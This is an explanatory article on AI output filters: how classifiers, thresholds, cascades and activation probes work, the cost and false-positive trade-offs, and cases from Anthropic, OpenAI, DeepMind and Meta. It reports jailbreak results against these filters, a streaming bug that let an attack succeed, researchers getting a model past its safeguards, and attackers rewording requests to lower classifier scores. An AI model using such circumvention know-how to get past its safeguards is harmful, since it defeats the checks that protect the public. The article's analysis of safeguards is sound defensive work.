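# Filtering the output of AI systems at scale: cost, tolerance, circumvention and self-restraint

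## What an output filter does and why scale makes it difficult

An output filter is an automated check on an AI system's answers. It runs separately from the model that writes them, and it can withhold an answer, cut it off partway or have a different model answer instead. The companies behind large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use output filters mainly where detailed help could contribute to serious harm, for instance with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. A filter usually consists of one or more classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to belong to a given class, here "should be blocked". The operator sets a threshold score above which the filter acts.

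Email spam filters work on the same principle and have the same main difficulty, which is volume. A filter on a popular AI service has to judge every exchange (a request and its answer) while the user waits, and nearly all of those exchanges are harmless. At that volume, even a small error rate produces many errors, and a small cost per exchange adds up to a large bill.

### One request through the system

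Suppose a pharmacology student uploads lecture notes to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asks how snake venom led to a drug for high blood pressure. The drug is captopril, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites as an example of a medicine that began with a poison. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the automated checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. A passage in the lecture notes can therefore set off a block even if the question alone would not.

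A classifier can block the request at this point, before the main model has written anything. If it does not, the main model processes the request and may decline it if it is harmful, as developers train their models to do. The model itself writes the text of such a refusal. Anthropic distinguishes this from a block by a classifier, although programmers see both under the same label, "refusal".

If the model does answer, the filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Chat services display answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a filter that waited for the complete answer would make the user wait too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an early Anthropic filter of this kind. After each token, its output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the stream once the estimate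 passed the threshold. That classifier read only the answer, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it. An answer in coded language can look harmless until it is read with the request that set up the code.

When a filter stops an answer midway, the user keeps whatever has already appeared. Sharma and colleagues checked this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In 117 of them, or 1.17%, another language model judged that the text shown before the cut already contained harmful information. In one round of testing, a software error also let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and the one attack that seemed to defeat the whole system turned out to depend on that error.

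The filter can allow the answer, block it or use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the blocked request. For example, Anthropic reroutes toxicology requests from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5 when classifiers label them dual use, meaning that the knowledge requested has both legitimate and harmful uses. Opus 5.5 still answers everyday educational questions about biology. The student's question could fit either category, so the classifier has to choose between them.

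OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that combine the model's refusals and live monitoring with "offline detection", in which the company looks for abuse after a conversation ends and can act against accounts. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction, the small amount of extra time, money or effort a person must spend to get what they want.

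### Why a model that already refuses gets a filter as well

Refusal training has improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in cyber jailbreak tests, Astra on its own refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still didn't refuse about one in twelve, and an attacker who can try again needs only one attempt to work. A universal jailbreak is a greater worry. It is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so it gives a person without expertise something close to a model with no safeguards.

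Sharma and colleagues turned to separate classifiers after training models to resist attacks that had previously succeeded. That resistance did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. Developers can also retrain a separate classifier without retraining the main model. The classifier may also fail on different inputs from the main model, which is why OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model's refusals. If a model stops 91.5% of attacks, a filter stops 95%, and their failures are unrelated, then 0.085 × 0.05, or about 0.4%, of attacks get through both. In practice the failures are at least partly related, because an attacker who knows about both layers will look for an input that gets past both, so 0.4% is optimistic.

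The first Constitutional Classifiers are filters named after their constitution, a set of written rules on which content is allowed and which is blocked. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. The developers use a language model to write requests and answers under each rule, then have these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They use the resulting data to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

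The prototype filter was robust but refused too many requests to be usable. In a red-teaming programme (paid or invited attempts to find a safeguard's weaknesses before attackers do), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it without finding a universal jailbreak. But it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The team then moved to a smaller classifier model, widened the rules on harmless content and reset the thresholds. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the revised filter cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute by 23.7% and refusals on live conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

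The 86% figure covers only strong attacks, because Sharma and colleagues had discarded every prompt that failed against a model with no refusal training. On a sample of what the human red-teamers had tried, the refusal-trained model alone let 14% through, and adding the prototype classifiers cut that to 0.5%. The 0.38-point difference amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic found it not statistically significant. The compute figure depends heavily on how people use the service. Prompts in the sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so some 97% of what the classifiers read was prompt. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak that got past the filter.

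A filter that misses some harmful output can still be worth having if the harmful project takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model, only as an illustration, of a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a novice with an unguarded model gets each step right 95% of the time. With the filter in place, the novice gets full detail on 60% of steps and only partial detail on the other 40%, which succeed half the time. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the novice's chance of completing the process falls by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)^50, or about 36,000; the paper's simulation gives a median nearer 100,000. The model treats steps as independent, whereas a real novice could recover from a mistake by asking again. The 60% figure also comes from the best attacker against the prototype, so it does not transfer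 directly to a filter mild enough to deploy.

### Errors, base rates and volume

A filter can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless exchange that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful exchange that it lets through. The number of each depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks, rightly or wrongly.

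Take a service with 100 million exchanges a day, and assume for illustration that 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful exchanges. Let the flag rate be 0.05%, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues measured in December 2025 for a filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They obtained it by shadow deployment, running the new filter on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. At that rate the filter blocks 50,000 exchanges a day. Since only 1,000 harmful ones exist, at most 2% of the blocks can be correct, even if the filter misses nothing. If it catches 900 of the 1,000, the day looks like this:

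| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,100 | 99,949,900 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 99,950,000 | 100,000,000 |

By most standards this classifier is accurate. It catches nine in ten harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks about one in 2,000 harmless ones. If the wrong blocks were spread evenly, a person who sends 20 requests a day would get one about every hundred days, but they are more common in some subjects than others. Sharma and colleagues found the rise in refusals more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so the 49,100 errors may miss most users and affect chemists and biologists repeatedly.

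Volume also rules out checking every block by hand. At three minutes each, 50,000 cases a day would take 2,500 hours, the work of more than 300 full-time reviewers. A flag rate of 0.38% would produce 380,000 cases a day, and the prototype's 44% would produce 44 million. For even half of its blocks to be correct while it caught everything harmful, the filter would have to cut its flag rate to 0.002%, a twenty-fifth of the measured 0.05%.

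Developers can read the flag rate from their logs. The base rate and the false negatives are much harder to know, because a harmful exchange that the filter misses leaves no flag. Developers therefore estimate misses from staged attacks, such as those behind the 4.4%, and false positives from ordinary traffic. The two estimates describe different populations, and combining them into a daily count of harmful answers requires guessing the base rate.

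A filter's false-positive rate also depends on what its developer counts as an error. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules. A vaccine researcher's dual-use question is inside that scope, so the company counts the block as correct even though the researcher intends no harm. A developer's false-positive rate can therefore be lower than the rate at which its filter blocks harmless users.

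### Cheap, tolerable and hard to get round

A filter that runs on every exchange must be cheap to run, mild enough that legitimate users accept it, and hard to get round. Any one of these requirements is easy to meet alone. A developer could make a filter very hard to get round by blocking everything, or avoid both expense and annoyance to users by blocking nothing.

Lowering the threshold makes a filter more robust but less tolerant, because it blocks more harmless requests along with more attacks. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Anthropic instead accepted many false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a model whose biological knowledge it considered dangerous if misused. It blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because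 refining the filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

More robust filters also need more compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute. In a related use of monitoring, OpenAI checks all of Astra's work with software tools for unauthorised actions by the model itself, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

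Cheaper filters tend to frustrate users more. A smaller classifier usually separates harmful from harmless text less well, so it has to block more innocent requests to catch as many attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations the main model has already computed. The probe cost almost nothing to run and resisted attacks well, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. They therefore had it pass suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier instead of blocking them itself.

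### Adaptive filters and self-enforcement

Developers can ease these conflicts by making the filter adaptive, so that it changes over time or varies by user. Anthropic rewrote the biology rules for Fable 5 after launch, retrained the classifier and, in its own tests, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk, while Anthropic uses "account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests.

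Differences between users matter so much because the share of a filter's blocks that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of harm. Suppose that 1 exchange in 100 is harmful in one group of accounts, and that the classifier from the table performs equally well there. Of 10,000 exchanges, it would block 90 harmful ones and about 5 harmless ones, so roughly 95% of its blocks would be correct, compared with under 2% across the whole service. This gain depends on the developer identifying the right accounts, and anyone wrongly placed in the group faces stricter treatment every day.

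Self-enforcement, meaning compliance that needs no block, likewise takes two forms. Users may hold back because they know the rules, expect a refusal or do not want to lose an account. A request they never send needs no check and cannot produce a false positive. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, and that company may police its own customers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, when a classifier declines a request, the response normally names the policy area concerned, such as "cyber" or "bio". A firm that sees the same customer repeatedly trigger the same category can warn that customer or end the service before Anthropic steps in.

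## Deciding what to block and how cautiously

Building a filter starts with a written policy that guides the training examples for its classifiers. That policy is hard to write for cybersecurity, because a defender and an attacker looking for the same hole in a program send much the same request. The policy Anthropic published in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers sorts requests into four categories.

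| Category | Reason for the grouping | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do this daily, but the potential for harm is high | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from one machine to others inside a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
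| Low-risk dual use | Use leans towards defence | Scanning public systems, research from open sources, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It prohibits these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and often appear in real attacks. In the high-risk category, an honest request differs from a harmful one in who is asking and whether they have authorisation, and a classifier that reads only text can't check either. The filter therefore blocks the ordinary work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

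Some of the distinctions are subtle. For example, the policy prohibits debugging malware but treats taking it apart to learn how it works as benign. Fraud, cheating in games and web scraping fall outside the policy, although other classifiers cover some of them. The categories describe how Anthropic wants its classifiers to behave, not how often they sort requests correctly.

### Judging a vulnerability by what other models can find

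A request to look for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could use, can fall into either dual-use category. Anthropic wants to allow most of this work because security specialists have long held that defenders, who learn what to fix, gain more from vulnerability reports than attackers do. It aims to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the search for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If several public models can find a flaw, an attacker does not need Fable 5, and blocking the request mainly hinders defenders. Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, in either case.

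Under this test, the right answer changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have given attackers something new. Finding it today would not, because every scanner detects it. Whenever another company releases a strong model, even one with weaker safeguards, more vulnerabilities move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one.

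The test is also easier to apply in hindsight. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities that its filter should have kept it from finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company later gave them the task. A classifier has to decide while the user waits, often before the main model has found anything, so it can only estimate how hard the flaw will be to find.

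### From two costs to a threshold

A policy sorts clear cases. For unclear ones, the developer also has to decide how much doubt is enough to block. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the classifier can read. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

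p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the filter should block whenever p is above the threshold

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, p* is 0.5 and the filter blocks whatever is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, p* is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Suppose 1,000 exchanges each have a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Blocking them all would, on average, wrongly block 999 users who meant no harm. Letting them all through would, on average, miss one harmful exchange, which is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks. The filter should therefore block all 1,000.

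How much evidence a filter needs before it blocks also depends on the base rate. The next table again uses the assumption that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful. Its last column shows how many times more common a text must be among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones before p passes the threshold.

| Cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks | Threshold p* | Evidence needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100,000 times |
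| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | none |

In the last row, the threshold has fallen to the base rate, so a developer following the formula would block an exchange even when the filter provides no evidence about it. A developer who believes a miss is this harmful should not offer the service in that subject. Anthropic came close to this position when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

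Because the threshold is much lower than "more likely harmful than not", the filter should block a wide band of exchanges that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls such a band the safety margin. It sets its classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Much of the low-risk dual-use category falls inside the margin, so the filter blocks many requests that Anthropic does not consider highly concerning.

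Anthropic's second reason for the margin is that a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's verdict only slightly will unlock only help within the margin, which is very unlikely to be dangerous. The company described the Amazon finding as a jailbreak of this kind. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats p as fixed, while an attacker rewrites requests to make p look lower. A developer who expects such rewriting has a reason to set the threshold below p*.

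### Putting numbers on the costs

The derivation is sound, but it needs inputs that are hard to get. One is p, because a classifier's score is usually not the probability that an exchange in real traffic is harmful. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A score of 0.5 then means that the text is equally typical of both groups. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful in real traffic, an exchange with that score still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful.

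The harm from a miss is even harder to estimate. An estimate would have to combine the chance that the user goes on to attempt something harmful, the chance that the model's answer makes the difference, and the size of the damage. For biological weapons, developers have no series of past cases from which to estimate any of these. Anthropic writes that the harm from misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic", but gives no figure. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the version with fewer safeguards), Anthropic also judged that the underlying model falls short of its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

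This kind of uncertainty makes the threshold similarly uncertain. If one expert considers a miss as bad as 1,000 wrongful blocks and another considers it as bad as 100,000, their thresholds also differ by a factor of about 100. At the assumed base rate, the first expert would run a fairly selective filter, while the second would close the service.

Wrongful blocks leave more evidence. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, it passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The gap of about five points is a rough estimate of how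 much a wrongful block lowers performance when an older model answers instead, although the diverted tasks may have differed in difficulty. The harm also depends on the user, because a security team in the middle of an attack may not have time to look the answer up elsewhere, as a student can.

Developers can choose what share of exchanges to block instead of estimating how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block. Cunningham and colleagues did this with some of their classifiers, setting the threshold so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The choice still implies how much worse the developer considers a miss, which it can calculate by working the formula backwards. Suppose reviewers look at the exchanges that only just crossed the threshold and find 1 in 1,000 of them harmful. The developer is then acting as if a miss were 999 times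 as bad as a wrongful block, and it can consider whether it agrees with that ratio.

The formula also helps compare harms whose absolute size nobody knows. A developer may be unable to estimate the harm from either a new exploit or a scan of a public website, yet be confident that missing the exploit is at least 100 times worse. The threshold for exploits should then be roughly 100 times lower. Anthropic's four categories are a coarser version of the same idea.

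### Why Google DeepMind's weights seem to point the other way

Google DeepMind had to make this trade-off for its own model, Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates, with weights of 50 for errors on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for errors on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic therefore appears to count ten times as much as a missed attack, whereas the earlier example treated one miss as equal to 10,000 false alarms.

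The two are compatible, because DeepMind's weights apply to error rates and the formula's apply to single errors. In the service with 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, one percentage point more error on ordinary traffic means about a million wrongful blocks, and one percentage point more missed attacks means 10 misses. If the million blocks are ten times as bad as the 10 misses, one miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks, which is the ratio in the earlier example. The agreement depends on the assumed base rate. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would make a miss only about as bad as 100 wrongful blocks.

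The low weight on hard negatives has a similar explanation. Security questions make up a small part of all traffic, so a high error rate on them adds few errors to the total. Kramár and colleagues accept occasional mistakes on these questions but want the probe almost never to flag ordinary prompts. The mistakes on security questions mainly affect people who work in security.

In an earlier version, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates, so they chose the weight partly based on results. The table compares the probe design they selected under both weights.

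| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Harmless longer security conversations wrongly flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

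The higher weight roughly halved the misses on short attacks, and more than tripled the false alarms on ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues warn that several of their results have large error bars, but the error rates all changed in the expected direction. False alarms had the largest relative increase on harmless security conversations.

### Flag rates, false positive rates and audits

To tell whether a threshold is too strict, a developer needs to know how many blocks are wrong. The flag rate is the easiest number to get, but it includes correct blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the filter blocks. Reports often don't distinguish between the two. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, call the same 0.05% both a flag rate and a refusal rate, and list lower "false positive rates" among their system's improvements.

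When harm is very rare, the flag rate and the false positive rate are nearly equal. In the earlier table of a day's traffic, the flag rate is 0.05% and the false positive rate is 0.0491%. But in the earlier group of riskier accounts, where 1 exchange in 100 is harmful, the false positive rate stays at about 0.05% while the flag rate rises to 0.95%, because the filter catches many more harmful exchanges. Anyone who judged the filter by its flag rate would wrongly conclude that it had become 19 times stricter.

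A flag rate also depends on the unit counted. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. If a session contained 20 exchanges and blocks fell on them independently, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. A falling flag rate doesn't show that a filter has improved, since a filter that misses more attacks also blocks less. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks is a large gain for users, but it doesn't measure misses. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but doesn't give a rate.

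To find out how many blocks are wrong, people have to read a sample of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does this for removed posts and explains its method in *Precision* (2025). It samples the content it has acted on, has reviewers label each item as violating or not, and reports precision, the share of removals that were correct, as a 95% confidence interval. Two people may review the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides.

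The same procedure would work for an output filter. The example filter blocks 50,000 exchanges a day. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 exchanges blocked on one day and find that 18 are harmful. The estimated precision is 1.8%, with a 95% range of about 1.0% to 2.6%, so the filter made roughly 500 to 1,300 correct blocks that day. The estimated false positive rate is about 0.049%, which is the flag rate (0.05%) multiplied by the share of blocks that were wrong (0.982). The review would take one person 50 hours at three minutes per exchange.

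Double review matters when correct blocks are this rare. If a single reviewer mistakes 2% of harmless exchanges for harmful ones, they will mislabel about 20 of the 982 harmless exchanges in the sample, which doubles the estimated precision. If two reviewers and a tiebreaker each make that error independently at the same rate, only about one wrong label remains. Reviewers should also record which of the four policy categories a blocked exchange belongs to. A simple right-or-wrong label would not distinguish blocks on low-risk dual use, which are a deliberate part of the safety margin, from blocks on plain debugging, which are mistakes that better training data might remove.

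Auditing blocked exchanges cannot reveal the harmful ones that the filter missed. In the example, the filter lets through 100 harmful exchanges among nearly 100 million, so reviewers would have to read about a million random exchanges to find one. Reading exchanges that scored just below the threshold is a better use of their time, though it will not turn up attacks that fooled the classifier completely.

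### What happened when Meta loosened its filters

Social media posts break the rules often enough that a company can also sample for violations its systems missed. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material, by having reviewers label a sample. It therefore has figures for both kinds of error from before and after January 2025, when it announced that it would loosen its automated enforcement. Its systems would keep looking for illegal and severe violations, but it would rely more on users to report milder ones.

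Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company reduced mistaken removals. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post. In December 2024, it was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

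Later figures suggest a smaller gain in accuracy. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta first estimated its worldwide precision, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. The American and worldwide figures are not directly comparable, but a company can cut its mistakes sharply just by removing less. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 400 with 40, mistakes fall by 73% while precision rises only from 85% to 90%. Meta did report acting on less content across a range of policy areas in early 2025.

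Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation changed little. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
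| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and labelling |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

After the first rise, Meta called prevalence "largely unchanged for most problem areas", while Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* led with the increases. Violent content rose by two or three views in every 10,000, which is a small change for an average user but an increase of more than a third.

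In the second quarter of 2025, Meta attributed a further rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and it took additional steps to limit the rise. This is the clearest evidence that the loosening itself did some harm, because a company has little reason to blame its own policy falsely. It is much less certain how much of the threefold rise in the table comes from that policy. Changes in labelling alone can move the measure. Before the loosening, better reviewer training raised the same figure, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). On Instagram, violent content was already rising at the end of 2024 because of changes to detection, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025).

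The 2026 figures are even harder to compare with the earlier ones. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence. It was also giving AI a larger role in moderation. An article on the news site bdnews24.com, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), reports employees' warnings that the new systems remove legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. A company spokesperson said that in tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

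An outside check found a much larger effect on comments directed at members of the US Congress. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined almost 8 million such comments on Facebook from before and after the change and found that abuse had tripled. The comparison has no control group, and the political climate also changed in those months. Still, the result is compatible with Meta's nearly flat averages, because comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and misses, like false positives, can be concentrated on a few people.

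Meta's experience applies best to mild and fairly common violations, because it kept using automated search for severe ones. When prevalence is near 1 in 1,000 and each miss does modest harm, it makes sense to set a threshold at which nine in ten removals are correct. For a filter against biological weapons, where harmful requests are far rarer and each miss could do far more harm, the same formula can justify a threshold at which only one in fifty blocks is correct.

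## Keeping the cost of filtering low

Nearly all the text a filter checks is harmless, so the cost of filtering depends mostly on the cost of checking harmless text. Early filters used a second language model to check every exchange, which could add a quarter or more to the cost of running the service. Anthropic reports that its newest published design adds about 1%. Most of the saving comes from screening every exchange with a very cheap check, which clears most of them, and running the expensive check only on the rest.

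### A second language model that reads everything

In the simplest design, a second language model reads and judges every exchange. If that model is about as capable as the one it guards, it can double the cost of the service, as Kramár and colleagues point out. A smaller model costs less. Anthropic estimated on its Alignment Science Blog that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of answering requests.

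A guard model also adds delay. In *RealGuard* (2026), guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters took an average of 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds to give a verdict. Writing an explanation, which an auditor might want, took another 218 to 245 milliseconds. This added much more delay than making the model eight times larger, because a language model can process a whole text at once but has to write one token at a time.

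The exchange classifier is a more thorough version of this design. It first reads the request alone and can block it. While the main model writes, the classifier reads the answer in small batches, each in the context of the request. Starting again from the top for each batch would take a lot of computation. In the sample from the first Constitutional Classifiers, requests averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so with batches of 20 tokens the classifier would go through the request 30 times. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues store the computation for text that the classifier has already read, so it processes each token only once.

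Even with this shortcut, the exchange classifier cost 50% more than the older pair of classifiers. The older system used a small model to check answers, while the exchange classifier has a model the size of Claude Haiku read both the request and the answer. It needed no special training, though, because the researchers found that their ordinary request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

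### What a cascade saves

A cascade avoids running the expensive classifier on everything. Its first stage reads all traffic and escalates only suspicious exchanges to the second. Let c1 be the cost of the first stage per exchange, c2 the cost of the second, and e the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c1 + e × c2

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage was an internal model about one third the size and cost of the second, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage's cost, c2, is 1, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share that the researchers give.

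The first stage accounts for most of the cost, so halving its cost would cut the total by 38%, while halving the escalation rate would cut it by only 12%. The researchers therefore replaced the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so counting its own cost as zero, the total fell from 0.43 to 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, a reduction to roughly an eighth. The total is now proportional to the escalation rate, but even a probe that escalated 40% of traffic would be slightly cheaper than the earlier cascade.

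The formula is only approximate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their first cascade needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and that the newer second-stage model, with faster software, would have cut compute threefold on its own. By the formula, the cascade should cut it by a further factor of 2.3 (1/0.43), for a total of about 7. The researchers don't explain why the reported reduction is smaller, but their inputs are rounded, and running two classifiers may add overheads that the formula leaves out.

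The two stages also need different thresholds. Escalating a harmless exchange uses some extra computing but doesn't bother the user, because the second stage can still clear it. But if the first stage clears a harmful exchange, nothing checks it again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. If the first stage escalates only 80%, the cascade cannot catch more than 80%, however good the second stage is.

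OpenAI has used a first stage for biology that filters by topic, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's as a fast classifier that determines only whether content is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an attack, but a topic filter also escalates harmless content, such as biology students' homework, so its escalation rate can't fall much below the share of traffic that is about biology.

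### How the probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The model needs them to write its answer, so a filter can reuse them for free. Cunningham and colleagues' probe takes the activations from all layers, multiplies each by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. For the token at position t, the score is

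z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the list of activations, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means that the text so far looks harmful, and a negative score means that it looks harmless. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

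Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one alarming word can cause a spike in a harmless text. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the spike alone does not make the passage look harmful. Shorter and much longer windows worked less well in their tests.

The training labels create another problem. Each label marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The best compromise would be a 50% probability of harm throughout the paragraph, so the probe would give many harmless openings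 scores that are too high.

The researchers avoid this by changing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They give each position in the text a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently scores it. If s_t is the smoothed score at position t, the weight is

w_t = exp(s_t) / (sum of exp(s) over all positions)

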